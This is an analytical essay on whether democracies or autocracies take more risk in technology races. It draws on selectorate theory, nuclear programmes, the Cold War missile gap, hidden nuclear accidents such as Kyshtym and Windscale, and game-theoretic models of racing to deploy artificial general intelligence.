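*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) starts from the size of the *winning coalition*, the group of people a ruler has to keep happy. In a democracy this is roughly half the voters, while in an autocracy it may be a few hundred officers, party officials or relatives. The theory is named after the *selectorate*, the wider group of everyone with some say in choosing the ruler.

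A ruler can buy the loyalty of a small coalition with money and jobs, but in a large coalition each person's share is too small to matter. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion to spare. An autocrat who depends on 1,000 people can give each of them $10 million, while a prime minister who depends on 20 million voters can give each of them $500. Suppose also that spending the money on a war would raise the chance of victory by 20 percentage points, and that victory is worth $5,000 to every citizen. The war effort is then worth $1,000 to each supporter, which is more than the voters would get in cash but far less than the autocrat's supporters would get, so only the voters would prefer the war effort.

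Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that because democratic leaders depend on successful policy to stay in office, they put more extra resources into a war than autocrats do. In a technology race, the same dependence would give an elected ruler more to lose from a rival's victory, and therefore a higher enmity.

Suppose a democracy's enmity is 0.7 and an autocracy's is 0.5, with disaster values of 0 and 0.25 as before. Effective enmity, which determines how much safety a state gives up, is then 0.70 for the democracy and 0.67 for the autocracy, so the democracy is now less careful than the autocracy. With decisiveness at 10, two such democracies racing each other choose a safety level of 0.286 each, and two such autocracies choose 0.30. When a democracy races an autocracy, both choose about 0.29 and the chance of disaster is 71%.

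With these disaster values, the prediction reverses if losing matters just a third more to a democracy than to its rival. If the democracy's disaster value were −0.63, which would match a halving of battle deaths, losing would have to matter 2.2 times as much to it as to its rival.

The selectorate argument predicts less safety only when money can't buy much more speed. In the war model, states try harder by spending more, which in a race would raise capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold capability fixed, so a determined state in their game can only go faster by cutting safety. If the democracy in the example could buy a capability lead of 0.1, it would choose a safety level of 0.34, and the chance of disaster would fall slightly, to 69%.

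Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also argue that democratic leaders are more selective than autocrats and start only wars they expect to win. If they choose races in the same way, the democracies that compete will mostly be ahead, and the attitude of the country that is ahead matters less than that of the country behind. But this selectivity offers no protection when the other side starts the race and the democracy feels unable to stay out.

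In data that Caverley presents for wars between states from 1816 to 1990, democracies won 62% of the time and other states 40%. Democracies may have won more often because they tried harder or because they picked easier opponents. Both explanations fit the theory, but the data can't separate them and include only 39 democratic cases. The theory's premise that losing a war does more political harm to democratic leaders than to dictators is also uncertain, because recent research concluded that it does not.

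### What happens to a ruler who fails

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a head of state who knows more about a foreign intervention than the public does. Citizens can't easily tell whether the decision to fight was sensible, so they may judge the ruler by the result. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but once a war is going badly, a ruler who will lose office for a modest defeat has little more to lose personally from a huge one. Such a ruler may therefore prolong or escalate the war in the hope of a lucky victory, which is known as *gambling for resurrection*.

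To put this into the race model, let a be the personal cost to the ruler of losing the race, and b the personal cost of a disaster. Both use the scale on which a safe victory is worth 1 to the country. A ruler who cares about these costs as well as the country's has an effective enmity of

(η + a) / (1 − d + b).

The table shows what two equally capable rivals choose if both have the same kind of ruler, with enmity at 0.5, a disaster value of 0 and decisiveness at 10. The personal costs are illustrative.

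| What the ruler expects | a | b | Effective enmity | Safety level of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal cost from either failure | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| To survive a lost race but fall after a disaster | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| To lose office after either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Prison or death after either | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| To lose office after a lost race but not after a disaster | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

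Voters who reliably throw out a ruler for either losing the race or causing a disaster make that ruler less careful than one with no personal stake. Punishing both failures equally makes them closer to equally bad for the ruler. Here, accountability increases safety only if the ruler's personal penalty for losing the race is less than half the penalty for causing a disaster.

The same reasoning can lead a democracy that is behind to deploy early. In the earlier example, deploying early gave the country that was behind a 20% chance of winning and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. It would do so only if its effective enmity was above 0.6, so a democracy at 0.5 waited. But if the democracy's ruler expects to lose office after either a lost race or a disaster, its effective enmity rises to 0.67 and it deploys early.

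Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) argues that the rulers with most reason to gamble in war are those who shut many people out of power but can't fully suppress them. They risk exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat. In Goemans's account, a highly repressive dictator can survive a moderate defeat by crushing the opposition, while a democratic leader who loses a war may lose office but can usually expect a peaceful retirement. The book tests this argument mainly on the First World War. Imperial Germany was one of the regimes in between, and Goemans uses this to explain why its leaders raised their demands and took bigger risks as their prospects worsened.

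In the table, Goemans's dictator resembles the ruler who survives a lost race, and the in-between ruler resembles the one who faces prison or death. The democrat falls between these two. If this carried over to technology, the least careful racers would be the in-between regimes, rather than full democracies or the most repressive autocracies.

This argument may not carry over well to technology races, because losing one need not look like losing a war. No army surrenders, and the consequences may take years to appear. A president with a fixed term may have left office by then, in which case a and b are both close to zero. No evidence comparable to Goemans's exists on technological disasters, so b is unknown for every kind of ruler.

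### Voters who pay little for weapons

In Caverley's theory, voters themselves have a reason to support risky policies. The theory centres on the median voter, who is richer than half of voters and poorer than the other half, and who usually pays less tax than the average. If a weapons programme costs 100 million taxpayers $100 billion, or $1,000 each on average, and is worth $800 to each of them, the country as a whole loses money on it. But if the median voter pays only $600 because richer people pay more, the median voter gains $200 and supports the programme. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for people taking more risk when somebody else bears part of the cost.

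Replacing soldiers with machines has a similar effect, since it spends money to save soldiers' lives, and voters can pass that cost on. France did some of both in Algeria. Caverley reports that between 1955 and 1957 it increased its troops there by two and a half times, but its spending on the war by nearly eight times. Caverley also says that, more recently, troops in Afghanistan and Iraq fired the Javelin, an expensive anti-tank missile, more than 2,000 times in places with hardly any tanks.

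In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), Caverley summarises the statistical findings and debates them with four other scholars. In surveys from 37 democracies, people with lower incomes are more supportive of higher military spending. Democracies spend a larger share of their defence budgets on equipment when they face a strategic threat. Those with heavily equipped armed forces are also more likely to try to change the international status quo by force. Caverley does not find this pattern among other states.

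Most of this affects whether a democracy enters a race and how much it spends, rather than how careful it is during the race. The median voter can make the rich pay the taxes but can't escape the danger of a worldwide plague. Moral hazard could still reduce safety where a minority bears the danger, such as laboratory workers or people who live near a test site.

David Lake, who introduced the roundtable, replied that autocrats can shift costs too, by taxing the poor or forcing them into the army, so autocracies probably remain more aggressive. Caverley answered that modern weapons are expensive and the poor have very little money to take. Lake also pointed out that the theory of the median voter has received little support in other areas of policy, which makes it a weak basis for the argument.

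Elizabeth Saunders objected that voters pay little attention to foreign policy and take many of their opinions from politicians. Caverley's book allows for a weaker version of the theory, in which cheap wars merely free leaders to do as they like. Saunders finds this version more plausible. If it is right, democracies would be less predictable but not necessarily more aggressive, and in a race the leader's attitude would matter more than the country's regime type.

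### Differences among autocracies

Assigning one disaster value to all autocracies overlooks the difference between a dictator whom nobody can remove and a party committee that can dismiss its leader. Jessica Weeks classifies autocracies by whether one person dominates the regime and whether the people at its centre are civilians or soldiers. This gives four types, whose names come from Weeks's research, as summarised in a University of Wisconsin–Madison profile.

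| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Several people share power | Machine (North Vietnam's communist leadership) | Junta (Argentina during the Falklands War) |
| One person dominates | Boss (Stalin) | Strongman (Idi Amin in Uganda) |

*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) argues that insiders in some dictatorships can punish a leader for foreign policy failures much as voters can. In regimes Weeks calls "machines", these insiders are civilian officials, who tend to be more sceptical about using force than the officers who support a junta. Personalist leaders, whether civilian "bosses" or military "strongmen", face nobody at home who can effectively punish them. Weeks found that machines were no more likely overall to start military conflicts than democracies. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) reports earlier findings that single-party regimes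 are somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and that personal dictatorships are more prone to conflict.

Starting a conflict is different from neglecting safety, and the types of autocracy may also face different dangers. Soldiers are more likely to seize power in a country under threat, and such a country might fight often no matter who governed it. The typology still shows that some autocrats answer to people who can remove them, so modelers should not assume that every autocracy is careless.

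Being secure in power can make a personal dictator either more or less careful. According to a summary of Weeks, *Dictators at War and Peace*, some authoritarian leaders can survive all but the most serious military defeats. In the table of rulers' fates, such security makes a ruler more careful, because the ruler can withstand losing a race but perhaps not a disaster. But nobody can stop a secure dictator who is ambitious or enjoys risk, and Weeks argues that such people are the most likely to reach that position.

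### Who seeks the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a more direct test of how much different rulers want a dangerous technology. Most earlier studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek them. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that those studies missed a difference among autocracies, because personal dictators have more reason than other autocrats to want nuclear weapons. A personal dictator fears a coup, so a strong conventional army is a threat as well as a protection. The scientists who run a nuclear programme are much less able to overthrow the dictator, and the finished weapon deters foreign governments from trying to. A personal dictator also faces few people at home who can object to the cost.

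The January 2012 draft of Way and Weeks's article covers the years from 1946 to 2009. They measure personal rule by eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. By this measure, Stalin and Mao count as personal dictators but their successors Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not, so the type of regime can change while the same party stays in power. Using one set of dates for nuclear programmes, personal dictatorships were seeking the bomb in 7% of the years they existed, compared with 2.1% for all other regimes. Using another set, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

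Way and Weeks find that the odds of seeking nuclear weapons in a given year are about eleven times as high under personal rule when they adjust for a country's number of land borders, a rough measure of how exposed it is. In versions that include national income, the odds are about five times as high. Almost all of that drop is because the income data leave out most years after 2000, when North Korea was seeking a weapon and Libya gave up. A few long programmes therefore strongly influence the size of the effect, although it remains significant when Way and Weeks leave out North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya in turn.

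Dictators who run programmes badly may spend longer on them, which would inflate the count of years, so Way and Weeks also analysed the starts of programmes separately. In any given year, personal dictatorships were between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely to begin a programme as other regimes. These estimates are based on only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the dates used, and some are significant only at the 10% level.

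Autocracies not run by personal dictators did not differ significantly from democracies in how likely they were to seek the bomb. Their estimated odds were 1.5 or 1.9 times as high, but with so few programmes the difference could easily be chance. In the terms of the race model, this is evidence that personal dictators place a high value on winning, or at least on having the weapon, but it does not show how much they mind an accident. Elected governments can also want the bomb badly. Way and Weeks note that it has often been very popular with the public in France, India and Pakistan, and that one earlier study found democracies more likely to seek it.

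### Wanting a weapon and being able to build it

The rulers who most want a nuclear weapon are often bad at getting one. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Jacques Hymans (2012) finds that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have definitively failed, and that most of the successful ones took far longer than expected. He compares cases including Iraq, Yugoslavia, Argentina and China, and attributes the slowdown to how the projects were managed.

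In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans says that most early projects took place in states with professional bureaucracies, which encouraged scientists and engineers to work to a high standard. Most later ones have been in "neo-patrimonial" states, where officials depend on the ruler's favour and politics stifles professional work. A researcher writing in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks describes how this happened in Iraq and Libya. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened state institutions to keep power in their own hands, which left them without the means to plan or review a complex project.

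Personal rule does not always have this result. Way and Weeks point out that Stalin dominated the Soviet Union but kept a highly developed bureaucracy. Hymans's main example of a success is Mao's China. Mao pushed hard for the bomb, but a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to run the programme, according to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). These cases suggest that the most important factor is whether a ruler lets experts work without interference.

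The dates that Way and Weeks list give the theory mixed support. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of serious pursuit to a weapon, Britain five, France six and China nine. Pakistan took 15 and North Korea 26. But India, a democracy for nearly all of that time, took 24 years, although it tested a nuclear explosive after ten. South Africa took only five in the 1970s. Later programmes also faced export controls, inspections and sometimes foreign attack. Hymans replies that these programmes often found ways around the controls, but so few cases can't show how much of the delay was due to bad management.

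Bad management lowers a state's capability, which leaves it further behind in a race and may let the leading state take more care. It also makes precautions slower and more expensive, because engineers who fear the ruler may hide problems or skip reviews. Suppose that a given level of safety slowed two equal autocracies 50% more than before. With an effective enmity of 0.67, they would choose a safety level of 0.20 instead of 0.30, even though their rulers feared disaster as much as before. Personal dictatorships may therefore have dangerous laboratories but rarely be the rival that puts the most pressure on a capable democracy.

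### What researchers would have to measure

To find out whether democracies or autocracies take more risk overall, researchers would need to know, for each type of regime, how bad the rival's victory and a disaster would each be for the country, and how bad each would be for the ruler personally. The evidence on casualties concerns only how bad a disaster would be for the country.

The ruler's personal costs could easily decide which state is more careful. Suppose an autocracy has an effective enmity of 0.67, and a democracy has an enmity of 0.5 and a disaster value of 0. If a disaster would cost the elected ruler 0.5 personally, the democracy is more careful only if losing the race would cost the ruler less than 0.5. If voters would punish a lost race more harshly than a disaster, the democracy would take more risk than the autocracy.

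Researchers could collect part of this evidence by recording which rulers lost office after a failed programme, a rival's breakthrough or a serious accident, and comparing democracies with each of Weeks's four types of autocracy. They could also ask officials what chance of disaster they would accept to avoid coming second. If the officials answered honestly, this would give a direct estimate of effective enmity. With either method, researchers would have to compare countries with similar wealth and similar threats, and check whether a determined government spends more money or takes less care over safety.

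## Secrecy, hidden accidents and mistaken beliefs about the rival

How a country is governed also affects how much its rivals can find out about it. A democracy publishes budgets, and its journalists and legislators question the government. An autocracy can hide a whole programme, as the Soviet Union did by putting its biological weapons laboratories in closed cities left off most maps. The worked examples so far have mostly assumed that each state knows the other's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues also work out what happens when states lack this knowledge.

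### What the racers know

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider three scenarios: *public* information (both states know both capabilities), *private* information (each knows only its own) and *no information* (neither knows even its own). They treat no information as a lower limit, since real states have at least some idea of what they can do.

The no-information scenario is never more dangerous than the private one. Whether public information is safer than private depends on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

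The reasons are easiest to see in a fully decisive race, where the formulas are short. With public information, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two capabilities divided by enmity, as before. With private information, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η), which rises with capability because a strong state can guess that it is probably ahead. The table applies both formulas with enmity set to 0.9.

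| Capabilities | Chance of disaster, private information | Chance of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 84% | 89% |

The strong state in the first two rows behaves the same way in both when it can't see how strong its rival is. When it can, it takes full precautions against the weak rival but abandons most of them against the close one. Making each state's strength public is therefore dangerous in close races, though secrecy is dangerous when both states are weak and each knows its own weakness.

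Close rivals who can see each other become much more careful when decisiveness (m) is lower and luck matters more. With enmity at 0.9, two equal states choose a safety level of 0.11 if m is 20, 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5. States with private information respond less as m falls, because they don't know whether they are in a close race, so public information becomes safer than private information.

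Private information does not have a large advantage in decisive races at these values. In the fully decisive limit, the article's formulas give a 49% chance of disaster with either private or public information, and 20% with no information. If capabilities range up to 1.9 instead of 1.44, the chance is 33% with private information and 40% with public. The ranking therefore depends on both m and how unequal the competitors are likely to be.

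Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's nuclear programme as an example of secrecy preventing a race. The government built its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and they argue that its rivals failed to respond because they did not know how far behind they were. The case is weak evidence, since few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

### One side open, the other closed

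Emery-Xu and colleagues give both states the same information in every scenario and leave spying and voluntary disclosure to future work. In a race between a democracy and an autocracy, the autocracy may well have better information, because it could read about its rival's programme in the press.

Suppose the autocracy knows both capabilities and is 0.2 behind, but the democracy can't see this. Decisiveness is 10 and enmity is 0.5. Both states have a disaster value of 0, so any difference comes from secrecy alone.

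| What the democracy believes | Democracy's safety level | Autocracy's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: the autocracy is 0.2 behind | 0.53 | 0.41 | 51% |
| The autocracy is equally likely to be 0.2 behind or 0.2 ahead | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54% |
| The autocracy is 0.2 ahead | 0.41 | 0.33 | 61% |

A successful bluff in the bottom row raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. It also lowers the autocracy's expected value from 0.31 to 0.23, because the democracy goes faster and takes less care.

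Hiding a lead has the opposite effect. If the autocracy is 0.2 ahead but the democracy is unsure, the democracy chooses 0.49 instead of the 0.41 it would choose if it knew it was behind. The chance of disaster is then 43%, compared with 51% when both know the truth. Averaged over both possibilities, the autocracy's secrecy makes this race slightly safer. Secrecy is dangerous when it hides weakness, most of all when the weaker side presents that weakness as strength.

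### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tried that bluff in the 1950s. In August 1957 it tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and that October it launched the satellite Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In February 1959, he announced that the country had organised mass production of ICBMs.

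The Soviet Union had built an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) but was not mass-producing it. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explain that the first Soviet ICBM was too unwieldy to be much use as a weapon, and that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site. Western analysts could not see this. They had few informants, and President Eisenhower stopped flights by the U-2 spy plane for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. Analysts needed pictures of every possible missile site to show that there was no large force, but even when the planes flew, they could not photograph most of them.

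American officials lacked reliable information about Soviet missiles, and their guesses tended to suit their own interests. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, predicted the largest one. The Army and the Navy predicted a much smaller one, and the CIA's figure fell in between. Opponents of the administration used leaked estimates against it, and newspapers exaggerated the Soviet claims. Both types of regime contributed to the mistake, because an autocracy could hide its weakness and the openness of American politics helped the false alarm spread.

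In 1961, satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, settled most of the argument over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The main source for the new count is the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret intelligence estimate from that September.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force in 1961 |
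|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, made in 1960 | About 200 missiles |
| Army and Navy forecast, made in 1960 | About 50 missiles |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Air Force dissent from the joint estimate | About 50 launchers |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 4 missiles |

The last figure does not come from the September estimate, though the intelligence agencies did allow that the Soviet Union might be able to fire from only "a few launchers". Either way, the American forecasts were far too high. The agencies' later forecasts were more accurate. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and a later estimate in the U.S. State Department's records put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963. The Air Force had predicted about 250.

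Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the United States' mistaken belief that it was behind the Soviet Union drove it into a dangerous build-up. They say it had 40 ICBMs by 1961, when it learned of its mistake, and more than 1,000 by 1965. They also conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing its true strength.

The timing does not fully support them, because by their own figures the United States built more than nine tenths of those missiles after it learned that it was ahead. The false alarm mattered because it had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes, and large programmes are hard to stop. But mistaken beliefs about Soviet numbers can't explain why the United States kept building after it had corrected them. Building more missiles also doesn't show that it took less care over each one. To use the episode as evidence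 about safety, researchers would need to show that American engineers skipped tests or accepted more accidents because they thought they were losing.

The bluff also doesn't fit neatly into the private scenario. In that scenario, states don't know each other's capabilities but do know the range those capabilities come from, so their estimates are right on average. The American forecasts were wrong in one direction for years. The example in the previous table, where a state believes a false claim, is closer to what happened.

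Telling the truth would also have been risky for Khrushchev. Bird and Bird note that the new estimate exposed his bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak. A state that admits to being weak may avoid a race but invite pressure in its other disputes with its rival.

### Two accidents in 1957

Secrecy about accidents does a different kind of harm, because other people can't fix a fault they don't know about. Suppose ten sites store waste in tanks with the same hidden flaw. If a tank explodes at one site and the operators explain why, the other nine sites can repair their tanks. If the operators keep the cause secret, the other sites may not discover the flaw until their own tanks explode.

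On 29 September 1957, the cooling system failed in a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, a Soviet plant near the town of Kyshtym that made material for nuclear weapons. The water boiled away, the remaining salts heated to more than 330°C, and the tank exploded. Most of the radioactivity fell close by, but about a tenth drifted north-east over farms and villages. The authorities moved about 1,100 people within two weeks, and the rest, more than 9,000, between eight months and almost two years after the explosion. In the meantime, some residents kept using pasture in the closed zone, partly because nobody had officially told them about the contamination.

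The Soviet government admitted the explosion on 16 June 1989, almost 32 years later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the Soviet news agency Tass said the admission was delayed because the plant was military. Tass also said that the authorities had moved more than 10,000 people "urgently", but only about one in ten were moved urgently. A detailed report on the causes and effects went to the International Atomic Energy Agency the following month, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA 1998).

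The West had heard about the accident long before from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, who mentioned it in a magazine article (Medvedev, 1976, in *Two decades of dissidence*). American experts did not believe him. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), a blog post on the affair, quotes one group of them as preferring to think that rumour had embellished a series of minor incidents. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than they had.

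American officials also drew the wrong conclusion about their own tanks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes a January 1978 letter from the Department of Energy to a congressman who had asked what the accident meant for American waste. The department replied that it could not think of any credible way for such waste to explode. It also assumed that Soviet storage methods in the 1950s had been much like American ones, which should have made reports of the accident more worrying. When an American team visiting the Soviet Union asked about the accident, its hosts said they knew nothing about it.

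The CIA made a similar mistake about the cause. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (CIA, 1978), an internal memorandum written that October, called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and advised against publishing an account of the accident, partly to keep the agency out of the American debate over nuclear power. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) says that the CIA had a clear picture of what had happened by 1960, and that American officials kept it quiet to protect the image of their own nuclear industry. The memorandum suggests that the picture was less clear, since the agency still rejected the correct explanation 21 years after the accident. But the CIA did know that a serious accident had happened, and American silence helped the Soviet Union keep it secret.

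Eleven days after Kyshtym, on 10 October 1957, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, headed an inquiry that interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits. It reported on 26 October, according to the introduction to a reprint of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

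Hansard (1957), the record of British parliamentary debates, records that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan promised on 8 November to give the country "the fullest possible information". He published what he called a less technical version of Penney's report, set up three committees to look into technical lessons and faults in the organisation, and took questions from other members of parliament. When one asked for independent investigators, Macmillan said nearly all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant.

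The original report stayed secret until January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that, according to the released papers, Macmillan told his cabinet that publishing it would not be in the public interest. He ordered a new version, and officials tried to recover every copy of the old one while giving its findings to an American atomic energy team. The authority's secretary said in 1988 that the government had mainly worried about how the Americans would react to full publication, since Britain wanted to keep its nuclear links with them. Bellona, an environmental group, says that Macmillan also feared for public confidence in the nuclear programme, because the report blamed negligent operators and poor instruments.

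How much the British public missed is disputed. A minister claimed in Hansard (1988) that everything in the newly released records about the causes and effects of the fire was already public. That may be true of the physical causes, which the published version described at length. But softening criticism of an organisation can hide the fault that most needs fixing. People who lived nearby also waited about 25 years for official estimates of the effects on their health, according to Bellona.

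The comparison still favours the democracy, which published an account within a month, while the autocracy published nothing for three decades. But it also shows that elected governments will conceal findings when a weapons programme is at stake. Britain's motive complicates the idea that accountability makes rulers careful, because Macmillan had reason to fear that his country would lose help in the nuclear race if it published an honest report.

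### Two accidents at power stations

The next two accidents happened at civilian plants, where both governments had less reason for secrecy. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. On 26 April 1986, a badly designed reactor exploded during a test at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. According to Tass, 31 people died and 50 million curies of radioactivity escaped, 25 times as much as the Kyshtym explosion had spread beyond its plant.

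| Accident | First official word to the public | Main official account |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, September 1957 | June 1989 | July 1989 |
| Windscale, October 1957 | Within days | November 1957, with the original report in January 1988 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | The same day | October 1979 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two days later | August 1986, though it played down faults in the design |

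Early statements about the Three Mile Island accident were confused and too reassuring, but reporters and officials could challenge them from the first morning. A presidential commission published its findings seven months later. The regulator then required better training and clearer control rooms, and the industry set up an institute where operators could share incident reports.

At Chernobyl, the authorities evacuated the nearest town the day after the explosion without telling the rest of the country why. They made a short announcement on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactivity on its workers. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a surprisingly frank account, but it mostly blamed the operators. International experts later placed much more weight on the reactor's design. Soviet engineers altered the other reactors of that type, and governments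 agreed on a convention requiring them to report accidents whose fallout could cross a border.

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each had a forerunner from which operators could have learned. In 1977, the kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at a power station in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake without damaging the core. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues about it, but the warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. In 1975, a reactor of the Chernobyl type damaged its fuel in an accident near Leningrad, and the staff at Chernobyl never received a proper account of why. Soviet secrecy explains why the Chernobyl staff were not told, but the American warning failed to reach the operators in an open country, without anyone needing to hide it.

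In each pair, the democracy told its public sooner. Four accidents can't show how much of this came from regime type, and the two Soviet accidents differed more in how soon the public was told than the two accidents of the 1970s and 1980s did. Kyshtym was a military accident whose fallout landed inside the country, while Chernobyl was civilian and its fallout reached Sweden. An accident that harms other countries is harder to hide from them, so secrecy may hinder learning most when the harm stays within one country.

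Hiding accidents can have one helpful effect in the race model, because a rival that believes a careless state is careful cuts its own safety less. But this effect lasts only as long as the rival holds that belief, and the secrecy leads to accidents that others could have avoided.

### Believing that only the rival is reckless

A state that can't see its rival's precautions may assume it takes none. In the earlier example of two equal democracies, each chose a safety level of 0.40. If each mistook the other for an autocracy with a disaster value of 0.25, both would choose 0.35, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 65%, although neither was careless.

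Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, describes a more extreme version of this problem. Two states are developing artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Let s be the probability that it works safely, V the value of a success, H the harm from a disaster and I the cost of deployment. The winner takes everything, and a disaster harms both states equally. A state that goes first expects

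s × V − (1 − s) × H − I,

and a state that comes second expects

−(1 − s) × H.

The harm from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when the state compares them. The state prefers to go first whenever V is above I / s, however bad the disaster. It may therefore deploy even when it expects a loss from deploying, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

Tan then supposes that each state thinks its own technology is safer than its rival's. The harm no longer cancels, and the advantage of going first becomes

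s_own × V − I + H × (s_own − s_rival).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium* and the situation the *Saviour's Trap*. A state that thinks it is more likely to succeed than its rival becomes more willing to deploy first as the harm it expects from a disaster grows. Suppose that deployment costs 10, and that a state puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.4. If it ignored the harm from a disaster, it would deploy for any prize above 16.7. If a disaster would do harm of 20, it would deploy for any prize above 10, and if the harm would be 50, it would deploy for any prize, however small.

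This reverses the usual argument about regime type. In the game of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that fears disaster can always slow down and take more care, but in Tan's comparison the probabilities are fixed when the state decides, so it can act on its fear only by winning the race. A democracy that cares deeply about accidents and distrusts an autocracy's engineers would be the most likely to fall into the trap.

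The result depends heavily on assuming that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Suppose instead that, if the state waits, the rival deploys only with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. With the same beliefs about safety, deploying carries a 40% chance of disaster, while waiting carries a 60% chance only if the rival then deploys. Fear of disaster therefore makes the state keener to deploy only if q is above two thirds. Below that, the worse a disaster would be, the more willing the state is to wait. Tan acknowledges a related result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that states can agree to be careful when the harm from a disaster is larger than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice to start racing, while his begins with the race already under way.

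These beliefs also need checking, because if two states each put their own chance of success at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4, at least one is wrong, and both may be. Tan cites the heads of several AI companies who have justified their speed by saying they would be safer winners than their competitors. Any number of competitors can say this, and the argument for going first will seem just as strong to those who are mistaken.

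Hidden accidents make such mistakes more likely. An autocracy that conceals its disasters gives its rival good reason to suspect the worst, and also makes the rival too confident in its own precautions. In 1978, American officials trusted their waste tanks partly because they did not believe that a similar Soviet tank had exploded. An honest Soviet account would have shown them that Soviet safety was poor, but also given them a reason to recheck their own tanks.

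## The atomic bomb and the space race

No government has written down the safety level it chose in a technology race, so historians have to infer it from what its engineers did. Three questions help compare rivalries: whether the autocracy accepted more danger than the democracy, whether the democracy lowered its own safety because of its rival, and whether a disaster would have harmed both countries or only the one that caused it. Even if the answers fit the model, regime type may not be the reason. An autocracy may also be poorer than its rival, at war or behind in the race, and any of these could make a government less careful.

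### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met to discuss how a nuclear bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything on Earth before it, and might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. If each reaction gave off enough heat to start more, the fusion would spread around the world, and a single test by either side would be enough to start it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Oppenheimer's superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

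The physicists began further calculations at once. According to Ord, these convinced Teller and the others that a runaway fire was impossible, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues write instead that Teller privately urged the government to delay, and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945.

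The physicists' own accounts suggest something in between. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, says in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that it never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. But Physics Today explains that the physicists could not call it impossible, because nobody had yet measured how readily the nuclei involved fuse. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with later, larger bombs, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

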